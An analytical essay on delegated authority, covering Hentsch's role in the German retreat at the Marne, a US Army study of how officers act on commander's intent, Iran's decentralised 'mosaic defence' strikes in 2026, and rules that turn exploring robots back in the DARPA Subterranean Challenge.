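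Hentsch reached Bülow's headquarters, a château at Montmort, at a quarter to seven. The shafts of the staff wagons pointed north, away from the enemy. Bülow called his position extremely serious. After a month of marching and fighting, his army could not deliver a decisive blow, the French were pressing round its right flank, and he had no reserves to put into the gap. Either he or his operations officer, Matthes, described Second Army as *Schlacke*, cinders. Bülow wanted Kluck to break off his battle and close up. Hentsch replied that First Army could no longer do this in the middle of a fight and might have to retreat, and that he had full powers to order a retreat.

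Neither Bülow nor Hentsch had up-to-date knowledge of First Army. Bülow had received no reports from Kluck, and Hentsch had come from Luxembourg, where nobody had recent information either. Yet everyone at the meeting agreed that First Army's situation was desperate, apparently because they took each other's pessimism for evidence.

News of Second Army's own front was more reliable. During the meeting Bülow learned by telephone that the French had broken through one of his corps, and he pulled his right wing back by 15 to 20 kilometres. The officers agreed that the last moment for a general retreat would come when large Allied forces crossed the Marne. At half past nine Hentsch reported to Luxembourg that Second Army's situation was "serious, but not desperate", and he then stayed the night for reasons he never gave.

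At dawn Hentsch talked again with Matthes and with Bülow's chief of staff, Otto von Lauenstein, while Bülow slept. They concluded that Second Army could hold only if First Army closed up, and that otherwise it would retreat behind the Marne. Hentsch agreed and left at six. Soon afterwards a pilot reported five enemy columns heading north towards the gap. They were advancing on the Marne, so the agreed moment for retreat was near but had perhaps not come. At 9:02 Bülow, who had consulted neither Moltke nor Kluck, told the neighbouring armies that Second Army was beginning to retreat.

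A message then arrived that First Army was moving its left flank back. Bülow took this to mean that Hentsch had ordered Kluck to retreat as well, but Hentsch was still on the road.

### Midday at First Army

Hentsch's 80-kilometre drive to Kluck's headquarters at Mareuil took more than five hours. He met supply trains, wounded cavalrymen and tired infantry streaming away from the front, and had to force his way through a town where people were fleeing from what they believed were bombs. Further on, someone told him, wrongly, that British cavalry was in the area, and frightened German reservists shot at his car. These encounters were real but unrepresentative, because he was driving behind the battle and meeting people who had left it. He saw nothing of the troops who were still attacking on the Ourcq.

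Hentsch arrived at about half past eleven. Hermann von Kuhl, Kluck's chief of staff and once Hentsch's superior, told him that the morning's crisis had passed, that fresh corps had come up and that the right wing was about to turn the French flank. Kuhl was not much worried about the British, who had been slow before. Hentsch answered that the other armies had stalled, that Second Army was cinders, and that the enemy had thrown Second Army's right-hand corps back across the Marne. He drew First Army's line of retreat on Kuhl's map in charcoal. Kuhl objected strongly that his attack needed time and that his exhausted, disordered troops were in no state to retreat. Hentsch then invoked his full powers and ordered the retreat in the name of supreme headquarters.

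Fourteen hours earlier, the same officer had told headquarters in Luxembourg that Second Army's situation was not desperate. His account had become bleaker during the drive, and Kuhl had no other source to check it against.

Hentsch's report gives a rather different account of the meeting. In it, Kuhl greets him in the village street by saying that First Army cannot stay if Second Army goes back, and a report comes in that one of the attacking corps is itself under attack. Hentsch also says he asked whether First Army, if it won that day, could support Second Army with its whole force the next day, and that Kuhl said no because of the state of the troops. The entry in First Army's war diary omits this exchange, and Hentsch maintained that the staff had written the entry only on the 10th. If he reported the exchange truthfully, it considerably weakens the case for fighting on, because a victory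 on the Ourcq would have come too late to help Bülow.

Kluck was two or three hundred metres away throughout, but neither officer sent for him. Hentsch left at one o'clock, and fifteen minutes later Kluck ordered the withdrawal towards Soissons.

### What the officers could know

Much of the later argument relies on facts that nobody at Mareuil had.

| Question | Evidence at midday on 9 September | Evidence that came later |
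|---|---|---|
| Was First Army winning? | Kuhl expected success within hours; by Hentsch's account one corps could not attack | None that settles it, because First Army broke off the battle |
| How dangerous was the gap? | Pilots' reports of enemy columns, and panic on the roads | British corps halted repeatedly on the 9th, and French cavalry stopped after crossing the Marne |
| Was Second Army finished? | Hentsch's word "cinders", and a French breakthrough the evening before | It had 10,607 casualties from 1 to 10 September, against 14,987 in Third Army |
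| What did Moltke want? | Hentsch's word | Moltke recommended a general withdrawal on the 9th, before Hentsch reported back; the Kaiser refused |

Hentsch could see how Bülow's staff behaved and what the roads looked like, but he had to rely on what each staff told him about the condition of Second Army's front and the fighting on the Ourcq. He believed the pessimists at Montmort over the optimist at Mareuil. This may have been temperament, since even his admirers thought him inclined to pessimism. But the risks were also unequal, because Germany would lose its chance of a quick victory if he wrongly ordered a retreat, and might lose First Army if he wrongly let it stay.

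Kuhl's position had changed since the morning. Until then his attack had to succeed. Now it had to succeed while his left flank stayed safe without Second Army. Suppose he gave the attack a 70% chance and the cavalry in the gap an even chance of holding. If these were independent, the chance of both was only 35%, which falls short of the threshold for continuing unless retreat is almost as bad as defeat. (The percentages are only an illustration, as no officer there calculated in this way.)

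### Why Kuhl obeyed

Kuhl had worked with Hentsch for years and had no reason to doubt who was giving the order, but he could not verify that Moltke had authorised it. On 5 September Hentsch had brought First Army a written order to turn and face Paris, but when asked, he had said there was no hurry. Edmonds recounts that Kuhl used this answer to justify continuing south. Because Kuhl had taken Hentsch's spoken word over a written order when it suited him, he was in a weak position to insist on a written order four days later.

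The news about Second Army mattered more than Hentsch's authority. Kuhl reasoned that if Second Army was leaving, even a victory on the Ourcq could not save First Army's left flank. Like the generals on their hilltops, neither army could safely stand alone, and this would have been true even if Hentsch had had no powers at all.

Kuhl could still have checked. At the speeds Edmonds gives, a wireless query to Luxembourg and the reply would have taken 16 to 24 hours, but an officer could have flown to Bülow that afternoon. Kuhl did not send one. The officer would have found that Second Army really was retreating, but he might also have found it in better order than "cinders" suggested and asked Bülow to stop the retreat.

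On 10 September Hentsch ordered Fifth Army to fall back, but Crown Prince Wilhelm and his chief of staff refused to do so without written instructions from the Kaiser or Moltke. They had a telephone line to Luxembourg, the Crown Prince was the Kaiser's son, and no neighbouring army had just exposed their flank. Fifth Army stayed where it was until Moltke toured the front himself on the 11th and ordered a general retreat.

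### The inquiry of 1917

Hentsch asked for an inquiry in 1914, but did not get one until Hindenburg and Ludendorff had taken over supreme command. Ludendorff cleared him in a memorandum of 24 May 1917. He reasoned that Bülow had independently decided to retreat, which was the situation foreseen in Hentsch's instructions, so Hentsch was entitled to order First Army to retreat. Kuhl also conceded that Hentsch had not exceeded his authority. Ludendorff left it to historians to decide whether the retreat was necessary.

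One weakness of the finding is that it treats Bülow's retreat as an event that Hentsch merely came upon. Hentsch had spent an evening and a morning at Montmort telling Bülow's staff that First Army was in danger, and had agreed to the plan under which Second Army retreated. He thus helped bring about the retreat that gave him his power to command. Hentsch was also the inquiry's only surviving witness to his private talk with Moltke, who had died in 1916.

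Hentsch had already given an account that suited the narrower reading of his powers. On 10 September he told Moltke that First Army had issued orders to withdraw before he intervened, and that he had only steered the movement. Herwig finds no document to support this and calls it disingenuous. The claim was partly true, because First Army had ordered its left flank back that morning, but that order did not amount to giving up the battle. Moltke was relieved by the report and raised no complaint about Hentsch's powers. Hentsch died in February 1918, but the dispute over his part in the defeat continued.

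### Needless or necessary

Many German officers held that Hentsch had thrown away a victory. One of Bülow's adjutants wrote as late as 1965 that Germany would have won within weeks if Hentsch's car had hit a tree. The German official history gave Hentsch's mission about fifty pages and described German units as about to break through everywhere. von Kluck (1920), in *Alexander von Kluck on the First Battle of the Marne, September 1914*, insisted that supreme headquarters had imposed the retreat on him. According to Pohlmann (2017), in *Kuhl, Hermann Joseph von*, Kuhl argued after the war that attacking would have rescued the situation. These men had an obvious interest in blaming someone else for the defeat.

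Herwig rejects the legend that Hentsch alone caused the defeat and mainly blames Bülow. He also thinks the retreat was a mistake. His best evidence is how slowly the British advanced. One British corps stopped until nightfall on 9 September after seeing a cavalry division and some baggage, and another halted after meeting a single mixed brigade. By dark only about half the battalions of one British division had crossed the Marne. He thinks Second Army should have stood firm, and Kluck and Kuhl should have demanded written orders, which would have taken two days to arrive and left them free to finish their battle.

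Edmonds came to the opposite conclusion, that the retreat saved the German army from a worse disaster. The French and British had 41 infantry divisions against 23 in the three armies of the German right wing, and on Bülow's exposed flank the French outnumbered him four to one. The Germans were short of ammunition, and no substantial reinforcements could arrive before the 13th. The British advanced slowly on the 9th but might have moved faster on the 10th, when more of them would have been across the river behind Kluck.

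First Army had a strong case for retreating once Bülow had gone, and it would have spent Herwig's two days of delay alone. Bülow's own decision is much harder to defend. He may have been right that his flank could not hold, but he began a retreat that committed both armies. He based it on a pilot's report and a guess about Kluck, even though he had aircraft, cars and idle telephone troops available.

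## Acting on intent given in advance: four US battalions and Iran's provincial commands

Moltke sent Hentsch to the front because he had no other quick way to direct armies he could not see. A commander can avoid this problem by issuing a commander's intent before an operation starts. The US Army borrowed the idea from the German army and put it into its main field manual in 1982. When subordinates cannot ask the commander what to do, the method depends on them choosing what the commander would have chosen. For years there was little evidence on how often they do.

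Lawrence Shattuck, a US Army officer who taught at West Point, measured how four US battalions acted on intent given in advance. In *Communication of Intent in Military Command and Control Systems*, Shattuck and Woods (2000) treat armies as one example of a kind of system that also includes air traffic control and nuclear power plant control rooms. In these systems, a distant supervisor writes the plan, and people on the spot have to adapt it when it does not fit the situation.

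### What sixteen company commanders chose

Two of the battalions were armoured, one was mechanised infantry and one was a ground cavalry squadron. Each battalion commander received a brigade order, adapted from a scenario at the Army's National Training Center in California, to defend a sector and be ready to counterattack. The commander and staff had a week to turn this into a battalion order with a statement of intent. The four company commanders in each battalion then had a week to write their own orders, which they briefed back to the battalion commander. The battalion commanders knew that the study was about intent, but the company commanders thought they were practising writing orders.

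An investigator then wrote two situation reports for each battalion. In the first, the companies could not complete their assigned task but could still achieve the battalion commander's ultimate aim. In the second, they had completed the task easily and had to decide what to do next. In both, the statement of intent contained enough information to guide them. Each battalion commander said what the company commanders ought to do, the company commanders said what they would do, and the battalion commander judged whether the answers matched.

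Sixteen officers with two reports each made 32 decisions.

| What counts as a match | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion commander accepted the decision | 17 | 53% |
| As above, without matches that came about by accident | 14 | 44% |
| As above, without decisions that differed substantially from the expected one | 11 | 34% |

In the three accidental matches, the company commander misread the situation but happened to make the expected decision. In three other cases, the battalion commander accepted a substantially different decision because the company commander's reasoning was broadly right.

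The 34% figure is the best measure of whether officers understood what their commander wanted them to do. It is probably too strict a measure of how well a company would serve its commander when cut off, because intent is supposed to allow more than one good answer. The 44% figure seems fairer for that purpose, but it still means most decisions were wrong or right only by luck.

The successful officers first worked out where friendly and enemy forces were. They referred to the procedures and statement of intent in the battalion order, and said they would have to coordinate with neighbouring companies before acting. A company that has lost contact with everyone can still do the first two things, but it cannot coordinate with its neighbours.

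The unsuccessful officers mostly did not mention the statement of intent. Some would not act without more information. Others stuck to their assigned mission after a major event elsewhere on the battlefield put the battalion's larger aim at risk. One wanted to reposition his company without enough time, so the enemy would have caught it in the flank as it moved. In some cases the two commanders understood a doctrinal term such as "delay" differently. This error is hard to catch beforehand because neither officer knows they disagree.

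The company commanders had served under their battalion commanders for between one week and 21 months, and those who had served longer did no better. With only 16 officers, though, a moderate benefit from familiarity could easily have gone unnoticed.

### How much weight the figures can bear

If the 32 decisions had been independent, the 95% confidence interval around the 34% would be about 20% to 52%. The real uncertainty is larger because each officer made two decisions and all four company commanders in a battalion worked from the same order, so one badly written order could have spoiled eight decisions.

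The study also had no comparison group. Officers with detailed orders and no statement of intent might have done worse, so the result does not show that stating intent is a mistake. The study used the battalion commander's view as the standard, but a company commander who disagreed may have had the better idea. The situation reports covered only cases in which the plan had failed or run out, so the match rate for ordinary orders could be much higher.

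The conditions were in some ways easier than in war, because the officers had days to study the order and the battalion commanders could correct misunderstandings at the briefings. But people may take less care in an exercise on paper. The best way to find out how much statements of intent help would be a larger study in which some companies received none.

Part of the difficulty is how commanders write their statements of intent. The psychologist Gary Klein collected 97 of them, ranging from 21 to 484 words. Shattuck describes a brigade commander who was proud of his statement, although most of it specified which unit should go where. A subordinate who could not carry out those movements would by definition have failed to meet the intent. When a battalion commander later asked what his task was, the brigade commander, with some irritation, told him to take care of one particular thing, or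 the other task force would not get through. Shattuck thought this reply expressed the commander's intent much more clearly than the written statement.

Units can understand the aim and still fail to act together. In the Sinai campaign of 1956, the Israeli general Moshe Dayan gave his brigades a target, a direction and 48 hours to reach the Suez Canal. Once, a whole brigade watched while two others fought for an objective. Dayan later blamed such failures on heavy reliance on improvisation without strong control.

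### Iran's mosaic defence

Iran's Revolutionary Guards, a force separate from the regular army, applied the same principle to a whole country. Mehr News Agency's *Irak-ABD Savaşından Alınan Ders; İran’ın “Mozaik Savunması” Nedir?*, an Iranian account in Turkish, traces the idea to the US invasion of Iraq in 2003. Iraq's defence depended on central command and lost coordination soon after US strikes hit command centres and cut communications. The Guards adopted what they call mosaic defence in 2005 and later reorganised into 31 regional commands. Each is responsible for part of the defence and can carry on with tasks set beforehand if it loses contact with the centre. According to The Soufan Center's *Iran’s ‘Mosaic Defense’ Strategy* (2026), each command has its own intelligence, weapons stocks and command system, and can call on the Basij, a volunteer militia.

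*Mosaic Defense and Dispersed Command* (Carvalho and Rego, 2026) points out that the full doctrine is meant for a land invasion, in which local units would harass the invader from behind. A commander's task there is fairly clear, because the enemy is the army that has entered the province. A commander with long-range missiles or drones has to choose targets in other countries, some of which may not be at war with Iran. General instructions that are adequate for fighting an invader may be dangerously vague for choosing those targets.

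Carvalho and Rego trace Iran's delegation of launches to its war with Iraq in the 1980s, when, they say, firing without senior approval made its forces much more effective. But during the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, Iran's missile salvos became less coordinated after Israeli strikes killed senior commanders. Carvalho and Rego think the loss of both commanders and launchers contributed to this.

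The next war began on 28 February 2026. The National's *Iran's 'mosaic defence'* reports that US and Israeli strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei, the defence minister, the army chief of staff and the commander of the Guards on the first day. Iran still kept firing at several countries for weeks. Carvalho and Rego give mosaic defence much of the credit. They also note that the American build-up had given Iran time to prepare its responses, and it is hard to tell how much each factor contributed.

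### The drones at Duqm

On 1 March, the second day of the war, Iranian drones hit the port of Duqm in Oman. One struck housing for foreign workers and injured one of them, The Jerusalem Post reported, and debris from another fell near fuel tanks. Oman had mediated recent nuclear talks between Iran and the United States, so Iran had little obvious reason to attack it.

That day an Al Jazeera interviewer pressed Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, about attacks on countries that had mediated for Iran. In his answer, reported in Arab Times' *Iran's military units are acting independently* (2026), he said that what happened in Oman "was not our choice" and that the government had already told the armed forces to be careful about their targets. He added that military units were "independent and somehow isolated" and were acting on general instructions given in advance.

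These claims are hard to reconcile. Either the warning about targets went out before the units became isolated, or at least some of them could still receive messages. Araghchi did not say which. He also did not name a unit or claim that anyone had tried to stop the drones.

His answer has three plausible readings:

- **Loss of control.** A local commander chose Duqm under the general instructions, and nobody in Tehran knew in time to prevent it.
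- **A deniable choice.** Someone senior ordered or approved the strike, knowing that Iran could blame it on a unit acting alone.
- **A convenient excuse.** Araghchi did not know who had chosen the target and gave the explanation least likely to offend Oman.

The excuse is compatible with either of the other two, because it concerns why Araghchi gave that answer, not who chose the target.

The Soufan Center favours loss of control as the explanation, taking Araghchi to mean that units beyond Tehran's direct reach had made a mistake. Such a mistake would not be surprising. If each of 31 commands independently had a 1% chance of striking Oman, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.99³¹, or about 27%. It is unlikely that all 31 had weapons that could reach Oman, but even with ten such commands the chance would be nearly 10%. A force can therefore attack a friendly country even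 if very few of its commanders misunderstand their instructions.

The Duqm strike may also have involved no misunderstanding. In Shattuck's experiment the battalion commander could say what the intended decision was, but outsiders cannot check the strike against Iran's general instructions in the same way. If those instructions told units to attack any port useful to American forces, the Iranian commander may have followed them correctly, and the error would then lie with whoever forgot to exempt Oman.

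Other remarks by Araghchi suggest that he chose his words for diplomatic effect. Mishra's *'Not our choice'* quotes him using the same phrase about events across the whole region, which he blamed on the United States and Israel. He had also posted on X that day that mosaic defence let Iran decide when and how the war would end. He was claiming that decentralisation gave Iran control over the war while also using it to explain a strike that Iran had supposedly not chosen. His statements are therefore weak evidence of how much control Tehran had.

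### The president's order to stop

A council of three held the supreme leader's powers until clerics could choose a successor. One member, President Masoud Pezeshkian, apologised to Iran's neighbours on 7 March for strikes on their countries. He blamed the strikes on the deaths of commanders, after which the forces "were leaderless and had to act independently" (MIA, *Iranian president apologizes for strikes on neighbouring countries*, 2026). He described their earlier authority as a kind of "fire at will" (Tag, 2026). The council had now directed the forces to stop attacking neighbouring countries unless attacks on Iran came from there.

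The attacks continued, as the Institute for the Study of War (2026), a US research organisation, recorded the same day. In *Iran war power rift exposed as Guards keep striking Arab neighbors*, the opposition broadcaster Iran International reported that the Guards attacked the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Bahrain, Kuwait and Iraqi Kurdistan shortly after the speech.

Some units may not have heard the order, but other explanations seem at least as good. Associated Press' *Iran's president apologizes for strikes on neighbors as strikes pound their cities* (2026) notes that the Guards had answered only to Khamenei, so their commanders could have heard the president and still denied that he had authority over them. The armed forces' spokesman, General Abolfazl Shekarchi, then said that Iran had hit only countries that gave America space to attack it. He was defending the choice of targets, which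 is odd if isolated units had chosen them by mistake. *Iranian President's Apology Showcases Leadership Rifts* (Nikounazar and Boxerman, 2026) reports that Pezeshkian himself backtracked after other leaders criticized him.

The order to stop also contained an exception, so it relied on local commanders' judgement almost as much as the general instructions had. An officer who believed that US forces were attacking from bases in the Gulf could keep firing and claim to be obeying. The Associated Press reported that the American strikes were not coming from the countries under attack, but an officer with little outside information could hardly verify that.

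*Tehran Apologizes for Gulf Arab Strikes as Missile Capability Crumbles* (2026), published by the Middle East Forum, an American advocacy think tank, rejects Pezeshkian's account altogether. On the first day, Iran reportedly fired 137 missiles and 209 drones at the UAE and attacked Bahrain, Qatar and Kuwait within hours. The article argues that such large, coordinated attacks must have followed a plan, and that Iran's forces therefore still had central command.

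The first half of this argument is persuasive, but the second does not follow. Commands with the same instructions and the same signal to begin can fire together without exchanging a message, as the two generals can if they agree over dinner to attack on Thursday. The outbreak of war would have been the signal. The first salvos are evidence against Pezeshkian's claim that units acted on their own initiative, but they are consistent with Araghchi's claim that units followed instructions given in advance. They also suggest that Iran's leaders had decided before the war to strike the Gulf states. The article does not list Oman among the first day's targets, so this evidence has much less bearing on Duqm.

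### Could anyone redirect the firing?

Better evidence of central control comes from later in March. On 18 March Iran struck gas facilities in Qatar, and President Trump threatened to destroy Iran's South Pars gas field if it did so again. The Institute for the Study of War's *Iran Update Special Report, March 24, 2026* (2026) records no observed Iranian attack on Qatari territory since that threat. Drone attacks on Bahrain rose from two a day on 21 and 22 March to 36 on 23 March and 19 on 24 March. The institute thinks Iran may have redirected drones from Qatar to Bahrain.

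An order from above is the simpler explanation for why Iranian forces held back from hitting Qatar for six days. Trump made his threat in public, so individual commanders could have heard it and held back without orders, but everyone able to hit Qatar would have had to make the same choice throughout. The institute also cites Israeli media reports that Iran had decided to limit attacks on Saudi Arabia. Those reports are less convincing, because Iran launched 47 drones at Saudi Arabia on 23 March, although only one the next day.

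By the third week, somebody could probably put a country off limits to attack. This does not show that anyone could have done so on 1 March, the day after the leadership's deaths, because Iran had since had time to repair its chain of command. But it does make isolation a weak excuse for the continued attacks on Bahrain, Kuwait and the UAE in late March.

### The ceasefire of April

The United States and Iran agreed to a two-week ceasefire on 7 April. Iran warned that news of it would take time to reach its military units, according to The War Zone's *Questions Loom Over Iran Ceasefire* (2026). The US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said Iran would be wise to find a carrier pigeon for its troops in remote places. At least one US B-52 bomber flew back to Britain with its weapons still under its wings, apparently because its mission had been cancelled.

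A delay of this kind can last much longer than the average message takes to arrive, because the firing ends only when the last command receives the ceasefire order. Suppose that headquarters sends the order every three hours, and that each attempt has an even chance of reaching any given command, independently of other attempts and other commands. After the first attempt, about half of the 31 commands have the order. After five attempts, on average only one is still without it, but the chance that all 31 have it is 37%. Raising that chance to 97% takes ten attempts, or 27 hours from the first to the last.

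*US, Israel and Iran Agree to a 2-Week Ceasefire* (2026) reports that the firing appeared to stop for a time before the UAE and Kuwait reported new attacks. If late news of the order were the only cause, the attacks should have become fewer and more scattered as the order spread. ACLED (2026), which collects data on armed conflict, describes attacks on four Gulf states that morning as a response to the bombing of an Iranian oil refinery at Lavan.

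Iran also attacked several points in the Saudi oil network, including the pipeline to the Red Sea. ACLED (2026) calls this the largest coordinated attack on oil infrastructure since the war began and says it cut Saudi production by 600,000 barrels a day. Iran justified the attack mainly by citing events in Lebanon, where it wanted the ceasefire to apply. Commands that had not heard of the ceasefire would have had no reason to join a coordinated attack over its terms.

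Iran's stated reasons are not conclusive, because a government may claim a strike as retaliation to avoid admitting that it failed to prevent it. Some of the smaller attacks may well have come from units that had not yet heard about the ceasefire. White House press secretary Karoline Leavitt allowed for this when she told reporters that ceasefires sometimes take time to come fully into effect, Fox News reported. But the size and coordination of the pipeline attack suggest that senior commanders ordered it.

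A loss of control is a plausible explanation for the strike on Duqm, though far from proven. It is a poor explanation for the wider campaign against the Gulf states, which began with a planned salvo and later changed direction in response to threats.

Iran's later statements and appointments suggest stronger central control but reveal little about the first days. When fighting flared up again in June, the military's joint command announced that it was halting offensive strikes (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In August the new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, filled six senior military posts and merged the general staff with the main operational headquarters. JNS's *Iran’s new command structure is built for the long haul*, an opinion article, describes this as a move to centralise command. Sleiman (2026), in *The Militant Republic of Iran*, emphasises that the appointments gave power to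 hardliners. Iran had to replace its dead commanders in any case, so the changes are only weak evidence that it regretted delegating so much.

### Authority that is hard to take back

Shattuck's officers made their mistakes on paper, and their commanders could correct them afterwards. An Iranian commander who misjudged a target could hit a neutral port before anyone in Tehran learned of it. Even a commander who understood his instructions perfectly could keep following them after the leadership had changed its mind. Better training in intent would reduce misjudgments, but it would not stop commanders from following outdated instructions.

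The second problem is hard to avoid, because authority meant to survive the loss of the leadership has to remain valid when nobody is giving orders. Higher command could make it expire after, say, 48 hours unless someone renews it. An enemy could then leave the whole force without authority to act by destroying headquarters and jamming its links for two days, which is what mosaic defence is supposed to prevent. If the authority has no time limit, higher command needs working links to cancel it, and those links may still be down.

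Limits on targets avoid part of this difficulty because units can follow them without contact. Instructions could list countries that no unit may attack without a new order. A named country is also harder to misunderstand than a term like "delay". If Iran's instructions had exempted Oman, hitting Duqm would have required disobedience or a technical fault, not just a commander's poor judgement. But the list may become outdated. If a protected country joined the war, isolated units would not be allowed to fire back at it.

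Higher command can also apply different time limits to different powers. Authority to fight invaders inside a province can be permanent, because invaders remain the enemy whatever happens in the capital, while authority to fire at other countries could expire after a few days. An enemy could still exploit the expiry to stop the missiles, but the units would keep the powers they needed for land defence, the doctrine's original purpose.

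## Robots exploring underground in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge

Robots that explore often have authority that expires. They may work beyond radio range for a set number of minutes, or until they have gathered a certain amount of data, and then their software turns them back. Teams used several such rules in real tunnels during the Subterranean Challenge, a three-year, $82 million competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. They sent robots into mines in Pittsburgh in August 2019 and into an unfinished power plant in Washington State in February 2020. The final, in September 2021, took place in a cavern in Louisville, Kentucky, on a course that combined tunnels, urban rooms and caves.

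No team had a map of the course, and nobody could go in. One human supervisor sat at a computer outside the entrance and could command the robots only while a radio link lasted. In the final, each team had 60 minutes to look for 40 objects, such as mannequins, backpacks, phones and gas-filled rooms. A report earned a point if it named the right kind of object and placed it within five metres of its true position. The report had to get out of the course before time ran out, so a robot that found ten objects and broke down beyond radio range could score nothing. Teams could also submit only a limited number of reports (25 for 20 objects in the earlier rounds), which discouraged guessing.

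Reporting early could also decide the result. Teams CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 tied on 23 points, and the tie-break favoured the team that made its last scoring report sooner. CERBERUS made its last report with more than a minute left and CSIRO Data61 with under 30 seconds left, so CERBERUS won the $2 million prize.

### How NeBula runs a mission

Team CoSTAR, from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and several universities, came second in 2019 and first in 2020. *NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2021) describes the software that ran its robots.

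Each mission starts from a *mission file*, a flowchart of behaviours that the team writes beforehand. A program called the *mission executive* works through the file and starts each behaviour when its turn comes. In one file for exploring caves, the supervisor confirms the start, and five behaviours run side by side. One sends the robot to the next frontier, the edge of the explored area. Another watches for places that need a radio relay and interrupts the exploration to drop one. In tests in a Californian lava tube, a four-legged robot covered an average of 400 metres per run this way, with no human input after the start.

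A second program, the *mission watchdog*, runs outside the executive. It monitors progress and radio links, and is meant to ensure that the robot can get its data back to the base whatever state the executive is in. The separation is sensible because an executive that stalls partway through a behaviour may never reach the instruction to go home.

The robots extend the radio network by dropping relays as they travel. By the final, a wheeled Husky could carry six relays and a four-legged Spot two. Saboia, Clark and colleagues (2022) explain in *ACHORD* how a robot decides when to drop one. It measures the signal-to-noise ratio of each link between itself and the base, and finds the weakest link on the best route. When that link falls below a limit, the robot picks a spot for the relay, preferably a junction with a flat, dry floor, and backtracks a little if necessary. It marks the planned drop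 on a shared map so that another robot does not drop a relay in the same area. If the relay jams in its holder, the robot tries another relay.

Relays did not cover much of the course. The course in the final was about 900 metres long. CoSTAR's robots dropped seven relays, but the farthest any robot got from the base without losing contact was 68 metres.

As robots drive, they mark *communication checkpoints* on the map so they know where they can regain contact, recording whether the signal at each was strong, weak or absent. A new relay makes old readings wrong, so the software predicts new ones from the distance to the relay. When a robot has more than 300 kilobytes of unsent data, it stops exploring and heads for the nearest strong checkpoint, or for a frontier next to one. It resumes exploring once the backlog falls below 200 kilobytes, even if it has not reached the checkpoint. If it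 waits at the checkpoint for 60 seconds and the backlog does not shrink, the network may be congested, so the robot moves to a strong checkpoint closer to the base.

Using two thresholds keeps a robot from repeatedly changing direction. With a single limit of 300 kilobytes, it could send one message, turn round, record a little more data and turn back again.

### What changed between 2019 and the final

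The earlier robots turned back simply because they had lost contact. At a practice event in April 2019, a Husky drove 200 metres into a Colorado mine and reported five objects, two of them correctly. It then entered a side passage, lost contact and returned to the start, as it was designed to do. It got back safely, but it had already reported its finds, so abandoning the side passage protected little more than the robot itself.

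*An Addendum to NeBula* (Agha, Otsu and colleagues, 2025) describes the version built for the final. Robots now kept exploring after losing contact, until their unsent data passed the threshold. In a limestone mine, the team also set a time limit, and a robot out of range for more than ten minutes retraced its steps until it regained contact. The team added routines for robots in trouble. A stuck robot first resets its route planner, in case the fault is in the software, and then tries to wriggle free. A fallen Spot tries several times to sit up. If these attempts fail, the robot waits and notifies the supervisor, who receives the message only if the robot is in contact.

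In the 2019 tunnels, robots that regained contact flooded the network with everything they had recorded while out of contact. By the final, the software sorted data into classes. Maps had to arrive complete and in order, finds had to arrive but in any order, and collision warnings had to arrive quickly or not at all. On the first practice day, the software still delivered finds in order, and long queues built up. Saboia and colleagues observed much shorter queues the next day, after the change. The new rule probably helped, but the second day also had four robots exploring instead of six, and six relays instead of one.

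### Explore further or report now

Suppose that a robot out of contact holds *n* unreported finds and expects *g* more if it goes on. Going on carries a risk *r* that the robot is lost with everything aboard, while returning now is safe. Going on is worth (1 − *r*)(*n* + *g*) and returning is worth *n*, so the robot should go on only if

*r* < *g* / (*n* + *g*).

With *n* = 3 and *g* = 0.5, the limit is 0.5/3.5, or about 14%. With ten finds aboard, it drops to about 5%. With no finds aboard, the robot should go on at any risk short of certain loss, as the Husky in Colorado might have done. Outside a contest, the price of the robot would lower the limit.

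CoSTAR's second practice run in Louisville gives a rough estimate of *r*. The team deployed five robots for 30 minutes. One fell, two got stuck and two finished. If the danger was constant, losing three of the five means a risk of about 3% a minute. The robot with three finds would then reach its 14% limit after about five minutes. Continuing for ten minutes carries a risk of about 26%, which is worthwhile for that robot only if the expected gain is at least one more find. Five robots are a tiny sample. The true rate for a working robot was probably higher, because not all of them ran for the full half-hour.

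The formula treats returning as the end of the robot's work, but early in the hour the robot can deliver its finds and set off again. If the time lost reduces its later finds by *c*, returning is worth *n* + (1 − *r*)(*g* − *c*), and the limit becomes *c* / (*n* + *c*). With *c* = 0.1 and three finds aboard, this is only 3%, so a robot near a strong checkpoint should report often. Late in the hour there is no time for a second trip, so *c* rises to *g* and the limit goes back up to 14%. Soon after that the robot has to head back anyway, because a find that reaches the base after the hour is worthless.

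CoSTAR's two triggers approximate this calculation, with time out of contact standing in for *r* and the amount of unsent data for *n*. The amount of unsent data is a poor measure of finds, however, because it also includes pieces of map. A robot with a large new map and no finds may turn back while one with three finds and a small map carries on. A trigger that counted finds would fit the scoring better, though rescuers sending robots into a collapsed mine may want the map as much as the finds.

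### Two teams' rules for turning back

CERBERUS relied more on its supervisor. Its walking robots normally backtracked, but the supervisor could override this by giving them a set amount of time to spend out of communication range. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* adds that the supervisor also decided where to drop relays, because radio signals are hard to predict underground. A wheeled rover could extend the network further underground with a 300-metre optical cable.

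| Robots | What turns them back | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| CoSTAR's Husky, April 2019 | Loss of contact | The start |
| CoSTAR's ground robots, 2021 | More than 300 kilobytes of unsent data; in the limestone mine, also ten minutes out of range | A strong checkpoint, or back along their path until contact returns |
| CoSTAR's drone Proxima, 2021 | Last waypoint reached, a time-out, or a battery down to 40% | The start |
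| CERBERUS's walking robots, 2021 | Loss of contact, or the end of a time budget | Back along their path until contact returns |

A time budget delegates authority to a robot for a limited time. It lets a person use knowledge that the robot lacks, such as how well the other robots are doing, but it also requires that person's attention. CERBERUS found that operator errors made up a significant share of its mistakes in the first two rounds, partly because one person was working under pressure at several computers. For the final, the team moved everything to one computer and let the robots make more decisions themselves.

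The final scores are not enough to tell which rule is better. CERBERUS scored 23 points, MARBLE 18, Explorer 17 and CoSTAR 13. But the built-in systems that moved CoSTAR's robots failed that day, and the team could not deploy the robots as planned. In the practice run the day before, CoSTAR had found 11 of 20 objects and ranked first.

That run also produced the clearest failure. The robot Spot 4 lost contact ten minutes after the start and fell 80 seconds later, with 22 messages about objects still unsent. The course held only 20 objects, so some messages must have been repeats or false alarms. A ten-minute limit could not have saved the data. Another robot, Spot 3, approached Spot 4 and relayed ten of the messages to the base. The longest that any robot went without being able to deliver data that day was 1,058 seconds, or nearly 18 minutes, and that robot was probably Spot 4.

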